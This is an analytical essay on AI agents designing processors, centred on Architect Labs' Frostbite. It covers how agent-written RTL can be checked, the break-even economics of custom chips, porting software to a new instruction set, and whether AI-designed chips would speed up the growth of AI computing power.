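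No established tool guarantees that an agent's RTL matches what people wanted. Defenders of AI-written hardware can answer that engineers already don't read everything, since few look at the gates that synthesis software produces or the machine code that a compiler produces. The analogy is weaker than it looks because RTL is the source code of a chip. Engineers who skip the gates or the machine code still read the source code and trust the tools that translate it.

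The analogy does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which people read the specification and leave the RTL to the agents. If Arcmodel is short and Architect Labs' engineers can explain every rule in it, hard-to-read RTL is an acceptable trade-off for a faster chip. If agents wrote most of Arcmodel and nobody has studied it closely, a proof would only show that the RTL matches Arcmodel, and no person would understand either. Faisal credits the team with Arcmodel, but the agents kept changing the architecture, and either people or agents had to update the model to match.

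### An independent check

The planned public FPGA version would give outsiders the easiest way to check the processor. They could run their own Vine programs on it and on the IVM and compare the answers. They would soon find common errors, and they would try programs the company hadn't thought of, but they would be unlikely to find a fault as rare as Intel's.

An outside engineer could also measure how good the company's tests are. MLSysBook recommends deliberately putting faults into designs and checkers to expose weaknesses, but notes that no set of tests covers everything. If the engineer hid 100 errors in copies of Frostbite's RTL and the agents' checks found only 80, real errors of the same kinds would probably have slipped through too. The method can't measure how well the checks find kinds of error nobody has thought of.

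The most demanding check would be to prove the RTL against a specification written by a separate team. That team would work from the manual, without looking at Arcmodel or the RTL, to write down what each Frostbite instruction should do. It would then run the proof with another company's formal tool, in case Architect Labs' own engine has errors. Shared misunderstandings would show up as disagreements between the two specifications, and people would have to decide which one was right in each case.

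The team could still let agents do most of the work. Formal tools prove each helper property before they use it, so a bad suggestion from an agent wastes computing time but can't make a false proof succeed. People would have to keep control of the specification, the assumptions and the choice of tool.

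## What cheaper chip design would change for the hardware industry

Even a working processor has to earn back its design cost. Usually only companies that sell or use very large numbers of chips can do that, and other companies buy standard chips and adapt their software to them. Architect Labs wants to sell custom chips to some of these other companies.

### The "designless" company

Architect Labs came out of stealth in June 2026 with $24 million in seed funding. Its founders, Ebrahim Hussain and Aaditya Subedi, met at Stanford and dropped out to start it. Hussain had worked on custom chips at Apple and Tesla, and Subedi had researched AI for code verification at Harvard. According to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*, the company has about 18 staff and says they have taped out more than 80 production chips between them.

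The company aims for a "designless semiconductor industry", according to its announcement in MBTmag's *New Firm Emerges from Stealth*. A customer would bring a workload and receive a chip, without becoming a chip company, committing to one architecture for a decade or risking a failed tape-out. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the intended customers as AI model developers, robotics startups and neoclouds (companies that rent out computing power for AI).

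Architect Labs argues that chip design can become a service, as manufacturing did. A company that wanted to sell chips once needed its own factory. Then TSMC, founded in 1987, began making chips to other companies' designs, and firms such as Nvidia grew large without owning a factory. Few companies can recruit an experienced design team, but one AI system could design chips for many customers at once. If design also became much faster, a customer could order a new chip when its software changed instead of continuing to use an old one.

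The comparison has limits because a workload specifies much less than the layout file a TSMC customer hands over, which both sides can use to check whether the factory made the right chip. A robot maker might bring this year's vision model, but the chip may reach its robots two years later and then run for five, so somebody has to decide how much to pay for the flexibility to run later models. The risk of a failed tape-out also remains. If Architect Labs takes on that risk, its whole seed round would cover only one or two sets of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print each layer of an advanced chip.

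Large customers can already outsource much of their design work. The Next Web reports that Architect Labs is targeting the custom-chip business of Broadcom and Marvell, which design AI chips for cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Broadcom and Marvell also supply proven circuits for fast connections between chips and arrange manufacturing and packaging. An agent that writes good RTL replaces only part of that service.

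Reusing a design is another way to make custom chips cheaper. *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design* (Dina, 2026) describes a startup that licenses a ready-made graphics-processor architecture to companies building their own AI chips. Customers give up some freedom but can share software with everyone else who uses the architecture.

### How many chips pay for a design

The Next Web puts the cost of designing a chip at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2018 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that designing a complex chip cost about $300 million on a 7-nanometre process and over $500 million on a 5-nanometre one. Companies rarely publish itemised budgets, so this example divides the $300 million using assumed shares. It assigns a little over half of the design labour to verification, in line with the estimates that Verkor's researchers cite.

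Suppose a robot maker pays $500 for each standard processor. A custom chip would cost it $300 to manufacture, package and test, so it saves $200 per chip. The number of chips it needs to break even is

fixed cost / saving per chip

| Fixed cost ($ million) | Conventional project | Design labour falls 90% | Software labour also falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, RTL and layout | 70 | 7 | 7 |
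| Verification | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Software | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Licensed designs and design tools | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Masks and test chips | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 300 | 156 | 75 |
| Chips needed to break even | 1,500,000 | 780,000 | 375,000 |

The same sum works for a company that sells its chips, with the profit on each chip in place of the saving.

Cutting design labour by 90% reduces the break-even point by only 48%, because almost half of the budget goes on other things. Even in the last column, a company that builds 100,000 robots a year for three years would lose $15 million on its own chip. It might do better with an older process. International Business Strategies estimated that a 28-nanometre chip costs about $50 million to design. At the same saving per chip, the company would recover that after 250,000 robots, even without AI. Such a chip would use more power, though, and might not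 be fast enough.

Buyers of expensive chips gain much more. If a custom AI chip saved a cloud company $5,000 compared with buying a standard one, the three break-even points would be 60,000, 31,200 and 15,000 chips. The largest cloud companies could already reach the first, but many neoclouds and model developers could reach only the third. Among Architect Labs' intended customers, neoclouds and model developers look more promising than robotics startups.

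Mistakes also become relatively more expensive. Most chip projects need at least one repair after the first chips come back. If a second set of masks and test chips costs another $15 million, it adds 5% to the conventional budget but 20% to the cheapest one. A customer of an AI design service should therefore ask who pays for a second tape-out before asking how fast the agents work. The agents' computing also adds to the cost, and they may run design tools far more often than people do.

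### Software for a new instruction set

Frostbite would probably need much more software than the chip in this example. Frostbite doesn't run programs for x86 and Arm processors, as TechSpot points out, and developers have to write in Vine instead. Vine's project page still describes the language as experimental.

If design labour fell by 90% but a new instruction set raised the software cost from $90 million to $230 million, the chip would have to sell 1.48 million units to break even. That is almost exactly as many as the conventional project needed, because the extra software cost would roughly cancel the savings on circuit design.

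Earlier instruction sets took many years to build up their software:

| Milestone | 64-bit Arm | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins or Arm announces the instruction set | 2011 | 2010 |
| The main Linux kernel adds support | 2012 | 2018 |
| A major Linux distribution offers full support | 2017 (Red Hat) | 2025 (Debian) |

Amazon offered its first Arm servers to cloud customers in 2018, seven years after Arm's announcement. Both software and slow early Arm server chips contributed to the delay. But Arm started with compilers and developers from the phone industry, an advantage that Frostbite lacks.

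Moving a program to Arm or RISC-V is also a smaller job than moving it to Frostbite. Most programs in C, the language of much basic software, need only recompiling and some fixes. They can still change shared variables and access any memory address, because Arm and RISC-V processors allow this too. An interaction net gives every value a single owner, so a C program in which several routines change the same table must be restructured before it can run well on Frostbite.

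Translating old programs would help Frostbite less than it helped Apple. When Apple moved its computers from Intel to Arm in 2020, translated programs ran fast enough for most users. A translator for Frostbite would have to imitate a program counter and shared memory, and would lose most of the parallelism that makes the design attractive.

Intel's Itanium, launched in 2001, is the usual warning about new instruction sets. It relied on the compiler to find instructions that could run in parallel, but compilers found fewer than its designers had hoped, and old x86 programs ran slowly on it. In 2003 AMD began selling a 64-bit processor that ran existing x86 programs at full speed, and Intel soon adopted AMD's extension of x86 for its own mainstream chips.

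### Tendrils and the demand for processors

Tendrils Compute, the Cambridge startup behind Vine, is both a partner Frostbite needs and a possible competitor. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) reports that Tendrils' four-person team announced a $30 million seed round on 10 November, eight days before Frostbite. Benchmark led the round, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund took part. Tendrils has published no benchmarks or tape-out date for its own interaction-net processor.

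Two companies working on the same kind of machine could share a language, libraries and programmers, which would make the software problem easier for both. But if Tendrils changed Vine to suit its own chip, Architect Labs could keep a separate version, since the language is open source. Each version would then have fewer developers.

Investors have a reason to want new processors now. AI agents spend much of their time running tools, such as searches and test programs, and most of that work happens on ordinary processors. Nexithon Technologies cites a 2025 paper in which this work accounted for up to 90.6% of a task's total delay. The memory maker Micron expects data centres to move from one processor for every four graphics chips towards one for every two, or even one for each. That would mean two to four times as many processors for the same number of graphics chips.

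Frostbite would struggle to meet this demand at first. Agents' tools are mostly existing software, such as web browsers, databases and Python programs, none of which is available for Frostbite. A data centre that bought Frostbite to speed up its agents would first have to port these tools.

### Whether agents can port the software too

Optimists reply that AI agents able to design a processor can also write its software. *Redwood* gives some support for this, because the AI system wrote the accelerator's firmware and kernels as well as designing its circuits. But a language-model accelerator needs a fairly small set of programs, while a general-purpose processor needs thousands.

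AI-written compilers are within reach. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of the language model Claude had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for x86, Arm and RISC-V. The agents could check their work against extensive tests and an established compiler. The programs their compiler produced ran slowly, which is a serious weakness for a chip sold on its efficiency, but a company could afford to spend a hundred times as much on improving the compiler.

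Google's experience suggests that porting is harder. By late 2025, the company had ported about 30,000 of its applications to run on Arm as well as x86. An agent it built for this work repaired about 30% of a set of past failures without help. Today's models are considerably better, so the rate would probably be higher now. But Arm and x86 processors are both conventional, and porting to an unconventional one might be harder.

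Porting a program to Frostbite suits agents very well in one respect, because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can rewrite a routine in Vine, run both versions on the same inputs and correct any differences. Nobody has to write a new specification, whereas writing one is the most delicate part of designing the chip itself.

Large programs are hard to port because they rely on many libraries. If a program uses 200 of them and each port has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Good tests would catch many of the mistakes, but the original developers will keep changing their code, and somebody will have to port each new version.

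Agents could probably make a useful collection of software for Frostbite in much less time than RISC-V needed. But the same agents would make it easier to move programs from x86 to Arm or RISC-V, and a customer might prefer that smaller change. Frostbite needs an efficiency lead large enough to justify the extra work.

Frostbite could more realistically start beside an ordinary processor, as graphics chips did. The ordinary processor would run the operating system and existing programs, and send suitable calculations to Frostbite. Suppose those calculations use 60% of a program's energy and Frostbite does them 3.83 times as efficiently, its held-out average. The program would then use 0.4 + 0.6 / 3.83 = 0.56 of the original energy, a 1.8-fold saving before counting the energy to move data between the chips. That saving is smaller than 3.83-fold, but developers would have to rewrite only a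 few routines.

### What Architect Labs plans next

The company's first step is the public FPGA version of Frostbite. Programmers could use it to find out how hard it is to write their own code in Vine, and the programs they gave up on would be as informative as the ones that worked.

Architect Labs also plans an operating system, which is a demanding test of the architecture. An operating system has to respond to whichever event comes first, such as a key press or a network message, and a pure interaction net can't express that choice. The designers will therefore need to add a controlled way for outside events to enter a net. They will also need to keep one user's program from reading another's data.

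The third plan is to release the RTL and the instruction set. Universities and companies wrote much of RISC-V's software without payment from Berkeley's researchers, because anyone could build a RISC-V processor without a licence. Frostbite could attract similar help if its licence is equally permissive. Architect Labs would lose little by releasing them, because it hopes to make money by designing chips for customers.

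The schedule for its commercial work is less certain. In June the company said that it had already deployed its system with semiconductor partners and that it expected AI-generated designs to tape out on leading-edge processes before the end of 2026. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified either claim. MBTmag reports that in the longer term the company wants its AI system to design compilers, system software and eventually the AI models together with the chips.

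### What the design-tool makers are doing

Synopsys and Cadence, which sell most of the software that chip engineers use, are adding agents to their existing tools. Synopsys announced its AgentEngineer technology in 2025 and described several levels of autonomy, like those for self-driving cars. Cadence followed in February 2026 with ChipStack, an agent that writes RTL and test environments, runs the tests and looks for the causes of failures. Cadence advertises up to ten times the productivity on these tasks. Cognichip, a startup that trains its own models for chip design, says its approach could cut development costs by three quarters and the schedule by more than half.

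These figures come from sellers, and making some tasks ten times faster speeds up a whole project by much less. If those tasks took up 40% of an 18-month schedule, the project would still last about 11.5 months. Tom's Hardware compares VerCore's 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months a commercial chip takes, but a commercial chip contains far more than one small core and must be prepared for manufacturing. OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño are a better guide, though it is unclear how much of that speed came from AI.

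The established companies have an advantage over the startups because they sell the tools that agents need. For example, OpenAI's models used Synopsys software to check their changes to AMD's circuits. Licences for design tools commonly limit how many jobs a customer can run at once, so a customer with fewer engineers and hundreds of agents might spend more on tools than before. The earlier example includes $35 million for licensed designs and tools. If $10 million of that were for tools, tripling the tool spending would raise the middle column's break-even point from 780,000 chips to 880,000.

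### What engineers would do instead

Janapa Reddi argues that architects will increasingly design the loop that produces, evaluates and rejects designs, as well as the chip itself. Architecture 2.0 says the bottleneck is now how quickly people can propose, test and justify credible choices, rather than a lack of ideas.

A small example shows what designing a loop involves. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a processor, of which 20 would really help, and synthesis takes six hours per change. Testing everything would take 6,000 hours. The architect therefore puts a fast, less accurate model in front and chooses how strict it should be:

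| Setting of the fast model | Useful changes it keeps | Useless changes it lets through | Hours of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fast model | 20 | 980 | 6,000 |
| Lenient | 18 | 98 | 696 |
| Strict | 12 | 20 | 192 |

The strict setting saves another 504 hours but discards six more good ideas unseen. Architecture 2.0's *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* describes fast approximate models like this one as inherently inaccurate but essential to an agent's search. Choosing the setting requires knowing where the model tends to be wrong, which people learn by designing chips.

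The architect also has to turn vague requirements into tests. For a chip with a 3-watt limit, MLSysBook warns against accepting a quick estimate of average power as evidence that the chip can stay cool under sustained load. An agent could meet a 3-watt average with a design that draws 6 watts half the time and idles the other half, but that chip might overheat during a long calculation.

Cheaper chip design would most affect the people who write RTL and tests. Redwood needed only two human architects. Verification engineers are the largest group on many processor projects, so they have the most jobs at risk, but they are also used to asking how a design could be wrong, which the new work requires.

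Architect Labs argues that the pool of chip experts is shrinking. If so, agents would partly fill vacancies. Cheaper design should also lead companies to design more chips. But if each chip needed 90% less labour, the industry would have to design ten times as many to employ the same number of people. Cutting the break-even point by about half is unlikely to produce that many new projects, at least until software also becomes much cheaper.

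No broad survey from 2026 yet shows how agents have changed staffing on chip projects. Companies may start by hiring fewer new engineers rather than making existing staff redundant, because new engineers often begin by implementing or testing a small block, which agents already do well. They would save money at first, but in ten years they could be short of people with enough experience to reject an agent's design.

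## Whether AI-designed chips speed up the growth of AI's computing power

AI companies are among the biggest buyers of chips, so better chip design could also speed up AI itself. The argument runs in a circle:

1. A better AI model designs a better chip, or designs it in less time.
2. A factory makes the chip, and data centres install it.
3. The AI company gets more computing from the same money and electricity. It uses this to train a better model and to run more copies of it.
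4. The better model designs the next chip.

If each round of AI-driven chip design yields roughly the same gain in roughly the same time, computing power grows at a steady rate, though a higher one than without AI. If each round is shorter than the last or yields a larger gain, growth keeps accelerating.

The founders of Ricursive Intelligence, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, hope that AI-designed chips will speed up the growth of AI's computing power. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026) quotes Goldie as saying, "The idea of a recursive self-improvement loop is what inspires us." Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says that the founders regard chip design as the critical bottleneck for AI progress, and that human labour, which AI could replace, makes up roughly 50 to 70% of the cost of a design. Peddie's *AI firm uses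 AI to speed up chip design* reports that the company wants to cut design time from years to weeks, but also that critics say AI has so far improved itself only on narrow tasks.

Faster design could improve each chip as well as deliver it sooner. The Redwood paper, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation, points out that engineers fix a chip's architecture years before production, while AI workloads change within months. They therefore add general-purpose features to handle workloads they can't predict, but the chip still runs inefficiently if it doesn't suit a new kind of model. Engineers who had to predict only one year ahead could leave out some of these features.

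OpenAI (2026) described a longer cycle when it announced its Jalapeño chip in June. It argued that better infrastructure leads to better models, which lead to better products, which bring in more customers and revenue to pay for the next infrastructure. This cycle could work without AI helping to design the chip, so a company that bought all its processors from Nvidia could make the same argument.

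### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, call them feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the programs that run models | Experiments, and sometimes a new training run |
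| Chip technology | The design of chips and the methods for making them | Manufacturing, testing and installation |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with AI and robots building and running factories | Construction of factories and machines |

Jalapeño's circuit changes and Ricursive's plans are part of the chip technology loop, which also includes research by manufacturers such as TSMC into new processes. An AI that shortened this research would speed up growth in a way that an AI writing RTL could not.

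Whether a loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) examines this condition for each loop. Suppose a new chip doubles the amount of AI research a company can do. If the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, the company finds it in 1.5 / 2 = 75% of the time the last one took, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much research, the company needs 150% of the time, and progress slows even though the AI is doing more work.

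### Chips that helped to improve themselves

OpenAI has come closest to completing a full round. Its models improved Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits before tape-out, and by June 2026 engineering samples of the chip were running one of its coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in the lab. OpenAI reports that its team then used Codex with GPT-Astra to help program the finished chip, bringing three open-weight models outside the original production plan to high performance within two months.

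The programming work belongs to the software loop, which is faster because a better kernel can run on every installed Jalapeño within days, while a better multiplier has to wait for the next version of the chip.

The round is also incomplete because Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others. The chip can still help with training indirectly. Reinforcement learning requires a language model to write huge numbers of practice answers, and the agents that work on chip design also need computing power. If Jalapeño does some of this work or serves customers, OpenAI can use more of its Nvidia chips for training.

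The AI's circuit changes account for only a small part of Jalapeño's lead in work per watt, so the models add only slightly to OpenAI's total computing power.

Redwood, the accelerator that Architect Labs' agents built from a specification by two people, is a more literal case of self-improvement. According to 凤凰网, a model running on Redwood found ways to improve the accelerator's timing and kernels, and running the model cost almost nothing. The paper adds that Qwen, an open-weight language model, helped design the next generation of Redwood while running on the current one, and calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement.

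The demonstration shows that a model small enough to run on Redwood can make useful suggestions about hardware, but not that Redwood was needed to get them, since the same Qwen model would have given much the same answers on a rented graphics card. For the loop to matter, the new chip has to let the company do design work it couldn't otherwise have afforded, such as running ten times as many agents or a much larger model. An FPGA running at 250 MHz is unlikely to do that.

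Architect Labs says that re-verifying Redwood after a change takes 48 hours. That figure excludes runs on the complete system, which take as long as the commercial design tools need. The 48 hours also end with a new configuration on an FPGA, whereas a manufactured Redwood would have to go through the factory after every change.

Frostbite's 4.59-fold gain doesn't carry over to AI's computing power, because Frostbite is a small general-purpose processor. Architect Labs expects similar architectural changes in AI accelerators, but accelerators have less to gain from the change made in Frostbite. Their matrix units repeat the same multiplications and additions in an order known before the program runs, so they have no reordering circuits to remove and little need to find parallel work at run time.

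Frostbite could at most help with the ordinary processors in an AI data centre. If these used 10% of the electricity and Frostbite did all their work 3.83 times as efficiently, its average on the held-out programs, the data centre would save

0.1 × (1 − 1/3.83) ≈ 7%

This estimate is optimistic because the existing software doesn't run on Frostbite. The agents' method may be more useful than the chip. Architect Labs could give the agents AI workloads and let them search for a new accelerator, but it has not yet published such a result.

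### From a finished layout to working computers

Jalapeño's schedule shows how long the steps after design take, even for a company in a hurry. SemiAnalysis dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and tape-out to about 16 months later, around October or November 2025. OpenAI had samples running by June 2026 and planned to start deploying the chip by the end of the year. The time from tape-out to planned deployment is therefore about 13 or 14 months, longer than the nine months OpenAI gives for the design.

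Manufacturing takes a large part of that time. The US Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in 2021 that a wafer on an advanced process spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, and that packaging and testing can take another six weeks. Engineers then have to debug the chip, tune the software and qualify complete servers.

Factory capacity limits how many chips can be made, however good their design is. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but Wei expected this to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. AI accelerators also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. Only a few companies can do this in large quantities.

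Memory chips are also in short supply, and a better processor design doesn't add factories to make them. Micron, one of three large makers of the stacked memory used in AI accelerators, said in December 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 output of that memory. It expected the tight supply of memory chips to last beyond 2026, and it could meet only half to two thirds of demand from several important customers.

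Companies disagree about whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's biggest problem was power, and that it could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in. In January, TSMC's customers told the company that its chips were the bottleneck.

The value of a better design depends on which of these resources is short:

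- **Electricity:** performance per watt matters most. If a data centre has a fixed supply, a chip that does 1.7 times as much work per watt delivers 1.7 times as much computing.
- **Factory capacity:** performance per unit of chip area matters most, since the number of wafers is fixed.
- **Memory:** neither measure may help. A company with enough memory for 100,000 accelerators can build only 100,000, even if its wafers would yield 110,000. It would gain more from a way to fit the same model into less memory, which may come from software.

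The last constraint is the hardware that companies already own. Suppose a data centre's power supply is fixed and its operator replaces a fifth of the chips, measured by the power they use, with chips 1.7 times as efficient. Its total computing power rises by 14% (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 1.14). Old hardware matters less to a company that is expanding quickly. If the operator instead kept all its old chips, doubled its power supply and used the added power for the new chips, average efficiency would rise by 35%.

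### How much shorter a generation could be

Suppose each generation in a single line of chips takes 24 months to design, which is within the usual range for an advanced chip, and nine months to manufacture and test. Nine months is generous compared with Jalapeño. If AI cuts the design time to three months, a generation takes 12 months instead of 33. Design is then eight times as fast, but the whole generation is only 33 / 12 = 2.75 times as fast.

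The difference is smaller with Jalapeño's own figures, which are nine months of design and 14 months of later work, for a total of 23 months. Cutting design to three months would reduce the total to 17 months, so the generation would be completed 1.35 times as fast.

Faulty chips would reduce the benefit further. If the 86% of chip projects whose first silicon fails each need one more six-month trip through the factory, the average project takes about five months longer. A generation would then shorten from 38 months to 17, making it 2.2 times as fast. If AI verification also made every chip work the first time, a generation would shorten from 38 months to 12, making it 3.2 times as fast. Better verification could therefore save nearly as much time as some of the faster design work, and it is the only way design tools can shorten the factory stage.

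To turn a generation's length into growth, let g be the gain in efficiency per generation and T its length in months. Then

yearly growth = g^(12/T)

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips became about 40% more energy-efficient each year. That is about a 2.5-fold gain over 33 months, so g = 2.5. If T fell from 33 months to 12 and g stayed at 2.5, efficiency would grow 2.5-fold each year instead of 1.4-fold.

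That result is too optimistic, because part of the gain comes from new manufacturing processes. The usual power saving from a new process makes a chip about 1.38 times as efficient. The remaining factor of 2.5 / 1.38 = 1.81 comes from design. TSMC took about three years to get from its 3-nanometre process to its 2-nanometre one, so suppose a new process arrives every 33 months however quickly engineers can design chips for it. Then

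yearly growth = 1.81^(12/T) × 1.38^(12/33)

| Source of the 2.5-fold gain | Yearly growth, 33-month generation | Yearly growth, 12-month generation |
|---|---|---|
| Design only | 1.40 | 2.50 |
| Design 1.81, process 1.38 | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| Process only | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Even the middle row holds only if engineers and agents can find in one year the design improvements that used to take almost three. Some of those improvements depend on things faster design doesn't speed up, such as new memory standards or experience with the previous chip. To match the old growth rate of 1.40, each yearly chip would need a 24% gain from design alone. The best result OpenAI's models achieved on blocks of AMD's graphics processor was 14%. If a whole chip improved by that much each year, total growth would be only 1.28, below the old rate.

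Chip companies already avoid part of the delay by overlapping their projects. Nvidia has aimed to launch a new generation of AI chips every year since 2024, although each takes much longer than a year to develop. OpenAI says its second generation is deep in development and its third is taking shape, though it has not yet deployed the first at scale. Faster design would mainly let these companies use fewer teams and design chips that suit newer AI models, rather than launch chips 2.75 times as often.

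The full 12 or 33 months still matter for the feedback loop, though, because the models that design new chips can't be trained or run on first-generation chips until those are ready. A company can start designing its third generation before then, but without that help from the first.

### Why the factory limits acceleration

The fixed nine months also change what happens if AI design really does accelerate. Suppose every new chip lets the agents finish the next design in 75% of the time:

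| Generation | Months of design | Design plus manufacturing and testing | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 27 | 60 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 19.1 | 101.6 |

Without the time spent in the factory, the design times would never total more than 24 / (1 − 0.75) = 96 months, however many generations there were. In theory, the company could then complete unlimited generations within eight years, which is the mathematical form of an intelligence explosion, but factory time limits it to three.

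The generations still get shorter, but they can never take less than nine months. Even if design took no time, growth would reach only about 2.5-fold a year by the formula above. AI could raise that limit by shortening the factory stage, making larger improvements in each design or speeding up the development of new processes. Forethought includes process development in the chip technology loop, so faster RTL is only the beginning of that loop. The chip production loop could also add factories, but it depends on construction and machinery, which take even longer.

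### Better algorithms are a faster route

AI companies can also get more from the chips they have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, says in 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that better training methods let models reach a higher level with the same amount of computing or less.

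According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Even so, Anthropic trained some of its leading models with less computing than outsiders had assumed, so a rapidly growing supply of chips cannot explain most of its progress.

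Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model of the same capability. The underlying paper (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far higher number. A commenter objects that its result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore beat them easily without any great advance at the frontier.

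The six-fold figure can be compared with growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If chips became 1.4 times as efficient each year, the rest of that growth must have come from using about 2.4 times as much hardware and electricity each year.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor now | With 12-month chip generations |
|---|---|---|
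| Better algorithms | 6 | 6 |
| More chips and electricity | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| More efficient chips | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| All three multiplied | 20 | 29 |

The total is only rough, because the first row covers training and the others cover all uses of AI chips, but the proportions are still informative. Measured in doublings, more efficient chips account for about 11% of current growth. With much faster chip design, they would account for about 21%, and algorithms would still contribute more than half. A 45% increase in the yearly total is large, but it would take years to build up because the new chips must first be made and installed.

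Algorithmic progress depends on hardware because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better chips would therefore also raise the figure in the first row of the table, by an amount nobody has measured well.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a method in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. It might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. AI companies limited to the smaller runs would have missed most of that gain. Davidson thinks the effect on a software-only loop is probably small, because companies seem to measure algorithmic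 progress every few months, too short a time for the size of training runs to change much. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

On present evidence, AI will speed up its own progress mainly through software, and better chips will add to this later. The order could change if algorithmic improvements became much harder to find, or if a new architecture made accelerators several times as efficient in one step.

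### How to tell whether the loop has started

The simplest evidence would be the development dates of successive chips from the same company. OpenAI could publish when work on each generation of Jalapeño began, when the layout went to the factory, when the first samples worked and when customers started using the chip. It would have to define the starting point the same way each time, because the gap between OpenAI's nine-month figure and SemiAnalysis' 16-month figure is larger than many of the improvements an AI tool might bring.

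A shorter schedule could have other causes, such as a more experienced team, so a controlled test would be better. The company could give the same block to engineers with conventional tools and to engineers with AI models, allow both the same time, and compare the circuits on the same manufacturing process. Using the same process would exclude the 1.38-fold gain that comes from the factory.

A second test should compare AI models. OpenAI's trial on PicoRV32 provides a hint, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored far higher than GPT-6 Astra. The loop can continue only if newer models keep finding improvements in circuits that experts have already refined. If three successive models improved a commercial block by 10%, 3% and 1%, the loop would be running out of improvements, whereas three gains of 10% would suggest that it could continue for some time.

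The link from chips back to models is harder to observe. Outsiders would need to know how much of a company's computing runs on chips that AI helped to design, and how much of that goes into research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its computing, what share of AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the company's agents. Chip design could be a separate item in the first two measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. A faster fall in loss would show that models were improving more quickly, but not whether chips or algorithms were responsible.

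Independent reviewers can see more, though they can't always report it. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Chip companies are just as protective of their designs, so a public account of the whole loop is unlikely soon.

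The efficiency of new chips will eventually be the clearest sign of faster growth, but one good year would prove little. The 12-month generation in the example raises yearly growth from 1.4-fold to about 2-fold, a difference of roughly 45%. Jalapeño's lead ranged from 1.5-fold to 1.9-fold depending on which language model OpenAI tested, so differences between tests could hide much of a single year's change. After three years, chips would be 2.7 times as efficient as today's at the slower rate and 8 times as efficient at the faster rate, a gap that the choice of test program could not easily explain.
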